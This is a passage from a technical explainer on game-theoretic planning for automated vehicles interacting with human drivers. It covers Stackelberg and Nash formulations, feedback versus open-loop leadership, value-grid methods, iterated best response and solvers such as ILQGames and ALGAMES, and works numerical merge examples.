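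A human driver cannot see the trajectory another car has planned. Fisac and colleagues object that responding to it would require the human to observe it or predict it exactly, which is hardly realistic except over very short horizons. They add that treating the human as a pure follower can make the car undesirably aggressive, because the modeled human never tries to influence the car.

In the merge, A's advantage as leader depends on B seeing A ease off and relaxing too. Suppose A eases off to 1.09 m/s, but B doesn't see this, expects the Nash speed of 1.5 m/s, and adds 2.5 m/s. A's cost is then 14.0, compared with 13.5 if it had played the Nash speed.

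A short horizon makes the assumption more plausible, but it also limits what the car can plan. A merge takes several seconds, and a car that looks half a second ahead cannot accept a small loss now to gain a gap that opens three seconds later. Sadigh says that real roads would require a longer horizon and more emphasis on safety, and concedes that the model would not work in adversarial situations. Fisac and colleagues plan over a longer horizon, using a game in which the leader commits to only one action at a time.

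### A leader with the right of way

Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out another weakness of open-loop leadership. Suppose that each driver's cost depends only on that driver's own motion, and that a hard rule forbids collisions. Then ∂JA/∂uB is zero, the influence term vanishes, and the leader can plan as if the follower weren't there, leaving the follower to avoid a collision. In their example, a slow leader cuts in front of a fast follower, which has to adapt. At a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

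In the merge, leading gives a driver a large advantage once the cars must end at least 4 m apart. If A leads and speeds up even slightly, B's cost is lower if it drops behind than if it passes, so B slows by 2 m/s. A's cost is almost zero and B's is 72, compared with 8 and 64 in the Nash equilibrium in which A goes first by adding 2 m/s. If B leads, it adds just over 4 m/s and A falls back, with costs of 32 for B and 72 for A. The leader goes first in both cases, and now both drivers want to lead. If both act as leaders, A holds its speed, B adds 4 m/s, and they end up 2 m apart, which counts as a collision.

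The planner by Sadigh and colleagues avoids the extreme version of this problem because the automated car's own objective penalizes closeness, even when the human would be the one to brake. The car's reliance on the human to avoid a collision then depends on the weight its designer gives that penalty.

### The price of predicting a reaction

Nested planning also takes longer, because the car must solve the human's problem for every plan it tries. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) note that simple physics-based forecasts need little computation but may be less accurate, while two-player game models capture the interaction but need a lot of computation. They therefore give the car three models of increasing complexity. In the first, the human holds speed and heading; in the second, the human optimises without regard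 to the car; and in the third, the human reacts to the car.

The car should switch to a better model of the human when the improvement in its driving is worth the extra computing time. Planning with every model to measure that improvement would use up the time the car is trying to save, so the switching rule estimates it. The rule uses the same derivative of the human's response to the car's plan to approximate how the car's next control would change under the better model, then compares the gain with the added time multiplied by a weight. In an emergency, the car switches straight to the best model, and afterwards it steps back down one model at a time. In a driving simulator, this matched the performance of always using the best model with far less computation. Most of a drive evidently doesn't require modeling the human's reactions, though merging into a tight gap does.

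### More than two cars

Sadigh calls the restriction to one human driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator. With several humans who also react to one another, it is unclear even how to formulate the problem. The simplest approach is for each automated car to account for its effect on one human and treat the actions of all other human drivers and automated cars as fixed. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), by Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, uses this approach to have automated cars nudge human drivers into arrangements that let a road carry more traffic.

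In the three-car merge, where C drives behind B, holding C at its equilibrium speed of 3.07 m/s changes the result only slightly. B's response to A has a slope of 1/4 if C's speed is fixed and 3/11, or about 0.27, if B and C react to each other. As leader, A would choose 1.40 m/s in the first case and 1.36 m/s in the second, compared with a Nash speed of 1.73 m/s. The difference is small because C's reaction affects A only through B. The approximation would be worse for a car that affects two humans at once, or for two automated cars that both try to influence the same human.

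The alternative is to put all the cars in an order, so that the first commits, the second responds and so on. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who Plays First?* that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard even when there are only two players and each solves a linear problem. Every further round of decisions moves the problem up one layer of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that theorists believe get steadily harder. The number of possible orders also grows factorially, so the eight aircraft on collision courses in their main example could commit in 40,320 different orders.

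For a given order, Hu and colleagues use sequential trajectory planning, in which the first vehicle plans its path, the second plans around the first, and the third plans around both. They prove that a single pass produces a local Stackelberg equilibrium if the vehicles interact only through avoiding collisions and the two vehicles in each pair bear the same penalty for coming close. The calculation takes little computation because the leader can disregard the others, a freedom that Le Cleac'h and colleagues criticise.

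Their algorithm, Branch and Play, then searches for the order with the lowest summed cost. It is a branch-and-bound method, which builds orders piece by piece and discards a partial order once it can no longer beat the best complete one found so far. The order it returns is the best one given the local solutions that sequential planning finds. Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated air traffic, a simulated drone swarm and small delivery trucks in a scale-model city, where it consistently outperformed baselines that included first come, first served and a Nash solution. In all three settings, an authority can announce the order and the vehicles broadcast their plans. Human drivers don't broadcast their plans or have an authority to announce an order, so on an ordinary road the method suits fleets of automated vehicles.

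### Working out who leads

Nobody assigns these roles among human drivers, so an automated car has to infer them. Hu and colleagues mention earlier methods that estimate from a driver's behaviour whether that driver is leading or following, but these methods are mostly limited to two players with fixed roles. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) allows the roles to change during the encounter.

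Their follower is more cautious than Sadigh's. It doesn't know the leader's plan, so it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which usually means yielding. A leader assumes the other driver will behave this way and goes ahead. Both drivers may take the same role, as when two people each wait for the other. The automated car predicts where the human's car would be if its driver were leading and where it would be if its driver were following. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the role whose prediction was closer to the car's actual position.

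In this model, the human also watches the car and tends to take the opposite role. A car that behaves like a leader therefore makes the human more likely to follow, and the planner can exploit this. The planner divides its horizon into two stages. The human keeps the current role in the first stage and may switch in the second in response to what the car did in the first. With two possible roles in each stage, the planner weighs four possible futures and requires a minimum probability of staying at a safe distance.

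In the simulated test, an automated car and a human-driven car approach an intersection on crossing roads, and the first to reach its entry line, 6.5 m from the crossing point, has the right of way. The automated car could get the human to yield without breaking the safety limit. Each planning round starts from the assumption that the human considers the automated car equally likely to be leader or follower, even if the car has been behaving like a leader for several seconds. Because the test was a simulation, real drivers may not give up the lead as readily as the model predicts.

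## Leader and follower moves at every time step

An automated car that commits to a whole plan relies on the human driver knowing that plan. Fisac and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the car commit to only one action at a time. At every step, the human sees both cars' positions and speeds and the automated car's current action, such as braking or drifting towards the lane line, and chooses a response before both cars move.

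The solution of such a game is a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, which Simaan and Cruz introduced in 1973 for discrete-time games. According to *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026), they defined it as a sequence of one-step leader–follower games, solved backwards from the last. The car's action depends only on the current state, while the human's depends on both the state and the car's current action.

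### Leading in each half of the merge

In the merge with two half-second steps, let A lead in each half. If the lead is y at the halfway point, B sees A's speed for the second half and responds with

uB = 0.4(y + 4) + 0.2uA.

A substitutes this response into its own cost and chooses uA = (8/29)(6 − y). The remaining costs are then VA(y) = (16/29)(6 − y)² and VB(y) = (500/841)(y + 5.6)². The first half is another one-step game of the same kind, with these as its final costs.

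| Solution | uA, uB in the first half | uA, uB in the second half | Final lead | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A announces a plan for the whole second | 1.09, 2.36 | 1.09, 2.36 | 0.73 | 13.09 | 33.52 |
| Feedback Nash, nobody leads | 1.23, 2.10 | 1.48, 2.52 | 1.04 | 12.44 | 36.21 |
| A leads in each half | 1.08, 2.11 | 1.24, 2.44 | 0.89 | 12.41 | 34.31 |

When A leads at each time step, it gains only 0.04 over the feedback Nash solution, while B gains 1.9. A has less influence than when B knew its plan for the whole second, because B now responds to half a second of driving at a time. For each metre per second A adds, B adds 0.13 m/s in the first half-second and 0.2 m/s in the second, compared with a third of a metre per second when B knew the whole plan.

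A also has no reason to abandon the step-by-step solution. When A announces a plan for the whole second, it commits to holding 1.09 m/s so that B will race less. By the halfway point, the lead is 1.36 m and B has already raced less in the first half. If A replans there, again as leader, it chooses 1.28 m/s and lowers its total cost from 13.09 to 13.05. A planner that recomputes its plan at every step, as almost all do, would therefore depart from the plan it announced. The backward calculation avoids this problem because each choice is already the leader's best from that state onwards.

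### Filling in the table of values

Real cars have costs that are not quadratic, so Fisac and colleagues store the two value functions on a grid. The program sets both value functions to zero after the last step and works back to the first. At each time step, it does the following for every state on the grid:

1. For every pair of actions uA and uB, it computes the next state and adds the human's running cost to the value of VB stored there. The total is qB(uA, uB).
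2. For each uA, it converts these totals into the probability of each human response.
3. For each uA, it uses the probabilities to average the human's total cost and the car's.
4. It picks the uA with the lowest average cost for the car, and stores the two averages for that action as the new VA and VB.

Step 2 allows for human error. An ideal follower would always take the response with the lowest total. Fisac and colleagues instead use the same kind of noisy model that Sadigh used to learn costs, with an added factor β:

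P(uB | state, uA) ∝ exp(−β qB(uA, uB)).

The inverse temperature, β, represents confidence in the model of the human. Suppose the human's cost is 2 units lower for giving way than for holding their place. The human then gives way with probability 0.88 if β = 1, 0.65 if β = 0.3, and 0.5 if β = 0. If overtaking is worth 10 to the car when the human gives way and −30 when they don't, its expected value is about +5 with β = 1 and −4 with β = 0.3, so the car should overtake only if confidence in the model is high enough.

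The human in this model also looks ahead, because qB includes the stored value of the next state, which reflects how the car will act from there. The human may therefore speed up now to make the car drop back later. The follower in the open-loop game of the previous section cannot influence the leader this way.

The running time is O(states × leader actions × follower actions × steps). At each step, the calculations for different states are independent, so a computer with enough parallel processors could in theory finish in time proportional only to the number of steps. Fisac and colleagues computed their tables in advance.

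### A coarse game for five seconds and a detailed plan for half a second

The eight state variables of two realistic cars are too many for such a grid, so Fisac and colleagues split the problem by time scale. A strategic planner uses a crude model of the cars to solve the feedback game over 5 s, in ten steps of 0.5 s. A tactical planner uses a detailed bicycle model to plan the next 0.5 s, in five steps of 0.1 s.

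The strategic model fits a straight two-lane highway. Only the distance between the cars matters, both travel at around 30 m/s, and their headings stay close to the direction of the road. A car can reach any lateral speed up to 2.5 m/s within one step, so lateral speed is a control instead of a state variable. Fisac and colleagues built two versions of the model.

| Version | State variables | Grid | Points |
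|---|---|---|---|
| Human stays in the left lane | relative position, car's lateral position, relative speed | 101 × 17 × 43 | 73,831 |
| Human may change lanes | the same, plus the human's lateral position | 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 | 226,800 |

The second version has a coarser grid in every direction. At the resolution of the first, it would have needed about 1.26 million points.

A third car would add three variables: its relative position, lateral position and relative speed. At the coarser resolution, the grid would grow by a factor of 75 × 12 × 21 = 18,900, to about 4.3 billion points. If every driver chose among 35 actions (seven accelerations combined with five lateral speeds), the third car's actions would multiply the work by another 35. A time step would then take about 280 million evaluations with two cars and 1.8 × 10¹⁴ with three. For this reason, Fisac and colleagues limit their method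 to pairs of vehicles.

The tactical planner minimises the car's cost over its half-second plus the strategic value of the state in which that plan ends:

JA = (sum of running costs over five steps) + VA(final state).

The value function thus acts as the terminal cost, and the car never executes the coarse actions. Storing the function requires one number per grid point, so the larger table takes up less than 2 megabytes, and the tactical planner can quickly look up both the value and its slope.

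Within the half-second, the tactical planner works like the nested planner by Sadigh and colleagues, but without the influence term. It therefore holds the human's predicted path fixed while it updates the car's plan, and changes that path only when it recomputes the human's response.

### Merging and overtaking in simulation

Fisac and colleagues compared the tactical planner alone with the two-level planner in three situations. The automated car's objective rewarded driving slightly faster than the human, being ahead, and using the left lane. The human also preferred the left lane and began each run there.

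| Situation | Automated car's start | Tactical planner alone | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge | Ahead, in the right lane | Merged slowly in front of the human | Merged quickly in front |
| Hard merge | Behind, in the right lane | Overtook but stayed in the right lane | Overtook and merged in front |
| Overtaking | Behind, in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook and returned to the left lane |

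In the overtaking case, the version that assumes the human stays in the left lane moved right, passed at up to 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed, and moved back. The version that lets the human change lanes first closed in from behind, because the human's value function would then favor moving over. If the human moved, the car passed on the left; otherwise it passed on the right. Nobody programmed this tailgating, which followed from a cost function that rewarded being ahead. Fisac and colleagues stress that the designer's objective determines how aggressively the car drives.

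To test whether the two-level planner did better simply because it looked further ahead, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical plan to 2 s and started the optimiser from three paths, steering hard left, hard right and straight ahead. The extended planner was too slow for real-time use, and they could not extend it beyond 2 s. It still failed to overtake, with or without the influence term, even when the simulated human knew its plan. It accelerated, expecting the human to make room, but the human sped up and the car stayed behind. When the human held a steady 24 m/s, the planner braked abruptly because at every step it predicted that the human was about to accelerate as hard as possible.

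Fisac and colleagues conclude that the assumption about what the human knows matters, and not just the length of the horizon. The second test supports this, because the tactical planner with the longer horizon cannot represent a human who ignores the car's plan. The first test is weaker evidence, since the 5 s game may have won partly because of its longer horizon. A lane change alone takes about 1.5 s, so a 2 s horizon is too short to show the benefit of a complete overtaking manoeuvre.

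Adding the influence term back to the two-level planner caused a collision. In the hard merge, both versions moved left before they had fully passed the human, counting on the human to make way. The version with a human fixed in the left lane became similarly aggressive when overtaking. Elsewhere the term made no difference, and it takes a lot of computation, so Fisac and colleagues left it out. The danger comes from treating the human's predicted response as certain, even within half a second.

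Lower confidence in the human model made the car more cautious. In the strategic game, it overtook with β = 1 and stayed behind with β below 0.3, so its behavior depends on a value that somebody has to set. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that even models of imperfect rationality may miss distraction, confusion and rule-breaking. The noisy model always makes a serious mistake less likely than a minor one, which is not true of a driver who hasn't looked.

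These results cover three situations on one straight road and do not include collision rates over many runs. The human was a simulated driver who optimised a short path and correctly predicted the car's next 0.5 s, just as the tactical planner assumes. Each road layout would also need its own precomputed table.

### Opening a gap in a truck platoon

In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games* (Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues, 2019), a real person drives a car that is overtaking four automated trucks in the next lane. The trucks drive in a line about 9 m apart to save fuel. They should normally keep the car from cutting in, because a wider gap increases drag, but should let it in if it is about to meet oncoming traffic.

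Only the nearest truck behind the car plays the game. The others plan alone, and each truck passes its planned path to the one behind it, so the game has only two players even though there are five vehicles. The strategic game switches between two simple models. In lane mode, the human stays in the left lane and controls only acceleration. In merge mode, the human is beside a gap, at nearly the platoon's speed, and chooses forward and sideways velocities directly. The lane-mode grid has 145,509 points with 49 action pairs each, and the merge-mode grid has 221,728 points with 140 pairs each, so ten time steps take about 380 million evaluations.

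A fixed 5 s horizon would poorly represent a crash that happens partway through it, so when the controller predicts a head-on crash within the strategic horizon, it shortens the horizon to end at the moment of the crash and adds a large terminal cost if the car is still in the left lane. The truck's cost also includes the human's crash with the oncoming car. Without this term, the truck might try to block the car by closing the gap.

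In the simulator, the driver steered with a keyboard and saw a 5 s countdown to the oncoming car. The two-level controller braked early and opened a wide gap. A controller with only the 0.5 s horizon did not brake until the car was merging, about 2 s before the oncoming car appeared. In another run with the short-horizon controller, the driver had to brake hard to reach the gap, and the truck almost hit the car. When the countdown was to an off-ramp instead, the two-level controller closed the gap slightly, but both controllers widened it if the driver merged anyway.

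Stefansson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They recorded a person driving with a truck that used the two-level controller, then replayed that driving against the short-horizon controller, so the person never reacted to the short-horizon truck. They report similar results when they recorded with the short-horizon controller instead. These are individual runs, and platoons that face several human-driven cars remain future work.

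### A whole plan with hard limits

Zhang (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, avoids the grid by going back to an announced plan. An earlier version of the controller allowed the other driver only one choice for the whole horizon, so that driver could not, for example, brake to open a gap and then speed up again. The new game lets each driver choose an acceleration at every step, and the driver who is changing lanes also chooses when to move across. The automated car always leads, whether it is in the mode for trying to enter a gap or the mode for guarding the gap ahead of it. The game is still open-loop, because the follower responds to the leader's complete sequence.

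Unlike the planner by Sadigh and colleagues, the game has hard limits on speed, acceleration and distance to other cars. The follower's problem is quadratic with linear limits, so its solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule "set the slope to zero" to problems with limits. Each limit has a multiplier that measures how strongly it affects the solution, and either the follower is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero. Zhang adds these conditions to the leader's problem, which turns two nested problems into one.

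The either-or conditions make the single problem hard. Twenty limits give about a million combinations, and a plan over many steps has more than 20 limits. Zhang's branch-and-bound algorithm first solves the problem without the conditions, then finds the condition that the answer violates most and creates two branches, one for each way of satisfying it. It abandons a branch when the problem there has no solution or its solution is already worse than the best complete answer found so far. To speed this up, Zhang drops the limits on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), links limits that cannot both bind, and solves for the possible lane-change times in parallel.

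The controller also estimates the other driver's cost weights from observed driving, starting after about 4 s. The estimate can be wrong when the driver is at a limit, such as maximum braking, because the observed braking then shows only that the driver wanted to brake at least that hard. One simulated cautious driver had a weight of 0.19 on acceleration but braked as hard as the model allowed for part of the time, and the controller estimated the weight as 0. It still recognised this driver as cautious and merged ahead, whereas it stayed in its lane beside an aggressive driver.

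Zhang's game-based controller had no collisions in 100 random simulated traffic scenes, and neither did a rival trained by reinforcement learning to respond to simple drivers. Zhang describes the game-based controller as faster, but reports average speeds of 15.9 m/s for it and 17.4 m/s for the rival. The surrounding cars followed fixed rules based on the car in front, so the scenes provide little evidence about how either controller handles a driver who responds to it.

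*Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) gives an exact reformulation for linear-quadratic games whose constraints involve both players. The leader must choose a plan that still satisfies these constraints after the follower responds. In a merge, for example, a leader's path may be safe in current traffic but unsafe once the follower makes its best response.

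Hu, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control*, get a faster answer by leaving the limits out of the follower's problem. Their subject is a car that cuts in with less than 1.5 s to a collision. The model of that car has a quadratic cost and linear dynamics, so its response at each step is a linear formula:

response = J × state + G × (leader's present action) + constants + a term for the leader's later actions.

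With the formula built into its dynamics, the leader has an ordinary optimisation problem, which still includes a collision limit. The computation takes less than 50 ms. The last term means that the other driver must anticipate the rest of the leader's plan, so this is not a pure feedback game. In simulation, the controller closed the gap against hesitant drivers and yielded to aggressive ones, and it improved safety by up to 79.8% over ordinary cruise control. Its estimates of driving style settled within about 1.3 s, but the simulated drivers' behaviour came from the same cost function that the controller was fitting.

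### Feedback leadership without a grid

*The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (Li, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2024) returns to games with leaders and followers at each time step, and computes equilibria only near a single trajectory. Any number of players move in a fixed order at each step, each seeing the state and the actions of those who moved earlier. The method writes each player's problem with the other players' decision rules as constraints, and combines all the KKT conditions into one system of equations.

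Li and colleagues handle the either-or conditions without Zhang's branching. They require the product of each multiplier and its constraint's distance from the limit to equal a small positive number ρ. This smooths the corner so that Newton's method can solve the system, and the solver then shrinks ρ towards zero. The leader's equations also contain the derivatives of the follower's rule, whose own equations contain the derivatives of the rules for the next step, and so on. Over a long horizon, these higher derivatives become impossible to compute. The solver therefore keeps only the first derivatives and treats each rule as locally linear, which in principle can lead it to a different equilibrium from the true one.

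The test case has two cars merging where two lanes become one, with eight state variables, 20 time steps and a hard no-collision constraint. The solver converged exponentially fast to an approximate local equilibrium, even from an initial guess that violated the constraints. It avoids the huge grid that eight variables would require, but its solution is valid only near the computed trajectory, whereas a table computed on that grid would cover every state.

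A feedback Stackelberg equilibrium may also fail to exist. If the follower's best response jumps, the leader's cost jumps with it and may have no minimum. The merge with a required gap of 4 m is a borderline case. When A leads, B drops back if A speeds up at all, so A wants to speed up as little as possible, but there is no smallest increase. B is indifferent when A holds its speed, and an equilibrium exists only if B drops back then too. The problem doesn't appear on a grid of actions because a finite set of costs always has a minimum.

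Replanning an open-loop leader's plan at every step is simpler than computing a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, but it can give a quite different trajectory. Li and colleagues construct an example where this happens even though nothing disturbs the state. They also show by example that a Stackelberg equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a Nash equilibrium. Neither replanning nor substituting a Nash equilibrium is therefore a safe approximation in general, though all the solutions are close together in the small merge above.

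*Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* objects that a leader cannot force the follower to accept a local optimum when a better one is available. This objection applies to any local method, but not to the strategic grid of Fisac and colleagues, because the grid tries every human action on its list.

Several recent methods extend step-by-step leadership to more vehicles, and each gives up something different:

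- *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (2026) allows some robots to lead others while the rest choose simultaneously, and looks for local equilibria.
- *TSC* (2026) replaces the value table with a neural network. Each vehicle treats neighbours with higher priority as its leaders, predicts their actions and learns a response. The network approximates the best response to those leaders, so it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.
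- *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses two state variables per vehicle, its speed and its distance from the centre of an intersection. The controller predicts where a short list of candidate actions would lead and picks one by a Nash or a Stackelberg rule, which leaves out steering altogether.

### Drivers who stop following

All these methods assign the roles in advance, usually with the automated car as leader. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) examines what happens when the human changes role. In its highway simulation, an automated car tries to slow down a human driver without crashing. The simulated human starts as a follower, takes the lead if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and goes back to following after a crash. A car that always played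 the Stackelberg leader could not predict these changes. It failed to slow the human down and had more collisions.

The experimenters invented the rule for switching roles, so the result doesn't show how often real drivers behave this way. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) partly fills that gap for overtaking by tuning the follower's response to real drivers' most common decisions and treating the remaining variation as random. However, the automated car still leads, and the tuned response will be wrong for drivers who decide differently.

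## Searching for a local equilibrium among several cars

When no car is assigned as leader, the planner has to look for a Nash equilibrium. A global feedback equilibrium can't practically be computed for three realistically modeled cars, so most planners look for a local one. They start from a rough guess at every car's path and improve it until no car can gain from a small change to its own. Because they never tabulate the whole state space, their computation grows polynomially with the number of cars instead of exponentially.

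The result of a local search depends on the initial guess, and the search may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium or never stop.

### One car at a time

The oldest approach is iterated best response. The planner finds the best plan for one car while holding every other car's plan fixed, then does the same for the next car, and keeps cycling through all the cars. Each step is an ordinary planning problem with one decision-maker.

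In the one-decision merge, A's best reply is uA = (2 + uB)/3 and B's is uB = 2 + uA/3. Starting from uB = 0, the choices run

uA = 0.67, uB = 2.22, uA = 1.41, uB = 2.47, uA = 1.49, uB = 2.50,

and approach the equilibrium speeds of 1.5 and 2.5 m/s. Each reply passes on only a third of the other driver's error, so a full round leaves a ninth of it. In the three-car merge, if A and C reply first and then B does, a round leaves a sixth.

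If the drivers' choices stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, because every plan is a best reply to the others. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) notes that the choices may instead cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When two drivers each choose one number, whether the choices settle depends on the product of the slopes of their replies. In the merge this product is 1/9, so errors shrink each round. If its absolute value is greater than 1, errors grow, and if it is exactly −1, they repeat forever.

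A small change to B's cost can produce a cycle. Suppose B now pays 12x' − 1.5x'² + 2uB², so that each extra metre of A's lead bothers B less than the last, until at 4 m a little more makes no difference. B's best reply becomes uB = 6 − 3uA, so B slows down when A speeds up, while A still speeds up when B does. From uB = 0, A picks 0.67, B picks 4, A picks 2, and B returns to 0. An equilibrium exists at 1.33 and 2 m/s, but the replies cycle around it without reaching it. If A also cared half as much about comfort, the swings would grow, with B choosing 0, 3, −1.5, then 5.25. Both versions converge if each driver moves only halfway towards the best reply at each step.

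Damping the best responses cannot make them converge when there is no equilibrium to reach. For example, a race leader who wants to block picks the rival's lane, while the rival wants the other lane. No pair of definite lane choices is stable, so the best responses alternate without end. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* suggests that this may not be a pressing problem in real-time control. A shared potential is one condition that rules out such cycles, because every exact best response then lowers the same function, as *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

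With a hard no-collision rule, the search can have the opposite problem and stop too early. Suppose the cars must end at least 4 m apart and the first guess has B adding 3 m/s. A's best reply is to add 5 m/s, which puts it exactly 4 m ahead. B cannot speed up without breaking the rule and would only lose by slowing down, so the search ends there, with costs of 50 for A and 82 for B. If the first guess had been uB = 0, the search would have ended with A adding 2 m/s and B adding nothing, at costs of 8 and 64. Both outcomes are generalised Nash equilibria, but the first is worse for both drivers. Neither driver can improve on it alone, because A cannot slow down until B does.

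Zhang and Tsiotras (2024), in *Residual Descent Differential Dynamic Game (RD3G)*, attribute the slow convergence of iterated best response to this kind of interaction, in which one car affects the other only through the constraint and over many rounds. A refinement called sensitivity-enhanced iterated best response changes each car's cost so that the car pushes towards the collision boundary and the interaction takes effect sooner. Engineers have run it on a full-sized automated vehicle against a simulated opponent.

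Each car's turn also requires solving a trajectory optimisation, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues warn that convergence can take prohibitively long. For comparison with their own method, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite a planner of this type that ran at two updates a second in a two-car race. The planner in *Driving is a Game*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, avoids these repeated optimisations by changing only the probabilities of a fixed list of candidate paths, so it can compute all collisions and distances once, before the first round. It converged after an average of 1.33 rounds when the car was standing in traffic and 2.22 in left turns.

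### A sequence of linear-quadratic games

ILQGames, the solver by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, changes every car's strategy at once. It extends the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for planning the motion of a single robot, and relies on the fact that linear-quadratic games are easy to solve for any number of players. Starting from some feedback rule for each player, it repeats four steps:

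1. Simulate all the players with their present rules, which gives a path for each.
2. Along those paths, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting game with the coupled Riccati equations. The solution for player i has the form ui = ûi − Pi δx − αi, where ûi is the control on the present path, δx is the deviation from that path, Pi contains the gains and αi is a correction.
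4. Multiply αi by a step size η between 0 and 1, adopt the new rules and return to step 1 until the paths stop changing.

The step size η sets how far the players move from their old paths (η = 0) toward the solution of the approximate game (η = 1). Full steps often made the search diverge, because the new paths lay too far from the old ones for the approximations to hold. With a small fixed step such as η = 0.01, the search usually converged. A planner for one robot can choose its step by checking that the cost goes down, but in a game one player's cost may have to rise for another's to fall. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that the search converges from an arbitrary start. The simple merge is already linear-quadratic, so one full step solves it.

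Solving the Riccati equations takes O(N³n³) operations per time step, where N is the number of players and n is the size of the joint state. Each car adds to both N and n, so the bound grows with the sixth power of the number of cars. A grid grows much faster, by a factor of thousands with every car. Measured run times have risen much more slowly than the bound.

The first test was the intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, which has 14 state variables. Each round took less than 8 ms on one thread of a 2017 laptop, and the whole solution took less than 0.25 s. In the solution, one car speeds up to pass in front of the other, then slows and swerves to leave room for the pedestrian. The second car also moves aside slightly, and all three help avoid a collision.

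In the hallway game, three people swap places. From 500 random starting strategies, the solver reached three clusters of similar solutions, which differed in who gave way. The experimenters replaced six starts that failed to converge, and the five runs that ended in near-collisions fell outside the clusters. All three clusters are plausible ways for the people to pass one another, so the starting guess determines which one the planner predicts.

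In the hardware test, where a small robot crossed a room with two people in it, each new plan started from the previous one and converged in under 50 ms. The robot's planner assumed that both people walked at constant speed, wanted to reach known goals, and put as much weight as it did on keeping 1 m apart. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption may lead the robot to leave less margin than if it took sole responsibility for avoiding people. They describe a typical run and give no collision statistics.

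Even when ILQGames converges, its answer need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The final rules are an exact equilibrium of the last approximate game, which ignores some higher-order effects of one player's inputs on another's cost. This is harmless for a single planner, because a path is a candidate optimum when the slopes of the cost are zero, and a quadratic approximation gets the slopes right. In a feedback game, however, the slope that A has to set to zero also includes B's reaction, which depends on how B's cost and both drivers' later rules curve. The approximation has only linear rules, so it can get B's reaction wrong, and A's plan is then the best response to a slightly inaccurate prediction of B. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) describes the fixed points of such methods as satisfying the equilibrium conditions only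 approximately.

Open-loop plans remove this error, because the other driver's plan does not react. Rowold and colleagues compute them with the same procedure, but solve each approximate game for plans instead of rules.

Laine and colleagues tried to keep both feedback rules and hard constraints. Like the feedback Stackelberg solver, their method drops the higher derivatives of the players' rules. It solves a linear-quadratic game with constraints in each round, and they call the result a quasi-Nash equilibrium. In their example, three cars are on a freeway and one changes lanes while trying not to inconvenience another. The method took four rounds and 5.14 s for 100 time steps. Evaluating the cost and constraint functions took 4.17 s of that, so better code might shorten the time considerably. This method isn't guaranteed to converge either.

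### Solving every driver's conditions at once

The third approach treats the game as one large system of equations. In an open-loop game, each driver solves a constrained optimisation problem, and a solution has to satisfy that driver's KKT conditions. Stacking all the drivers' conditions gives as many equations as unknowns, and Newton's method can solve them. Each iteration linearises the equations, solves the resulting linear system, and moves to its solution.

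ALGAMES, the solver by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, does this with an augmented Lagrangian for each driver:

Li = Ji + μi · D + λ · C + ½ρC².

D = 0 stands for the dynamics over the whole horizon, and C ≤ 0 for the limits, including the rule against collisions. The multipliers μi and λ act as prices for breaking them, and ρ is the weight of an extra penalty. The solver works as follows:

1. Let every car coast from its present state with no control, and set all multipliers to zero.
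2. Use Newton's method to find paths and controls at which every driver's Li has zero slope and the dynamics hold. Shorten any step that does not reduce the total error.
3. Raise λ by ρ times the remaining violation of each limit, without letting it fall below zero, and multiply ρ by 10.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the violations are negligible.

For example, in the merge with a required gap of 4 m, the limit is C = 4 − x' if A goes first. The costs are quadratic, so one Newton step solves each round exactly.

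| Round | Penalty weight ρ | Price λ | uA, uB | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.80, 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.40 | 2.66, 1.34 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 100 | 9.26 | 2.99, 1.01 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 11.89 | 3.00, 1.00 | 4.00 |

After four rounds, the gap is within about a tenth of a millimetre of 4 m. The multiplier λ approaches 12 and enforces the gap, so the penalty does not need a large weight. A penalty alone would need a weight of about 12,000 to come within a millimetre, and weights that large make the equations ill-conditioned.

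This calculation uses the same λ for both drivers, which selects one equilibrium, called a variational equilibrium, from the range in which A goes first. The shared λ makes the problem well defined, but the equilibrium it selects is not especially good. The costs are 18 for A and 66 for B, and both would be lower at 2 and 0 m/s.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared ALGAMES with ILQGames on a ramp merge and an intersection, with a 5 s horizon. They penalized ILQGames solutions for violating the limits and stopped both solvers at the same small level of violation. Times are averages over 100 runs, in milliseconds.

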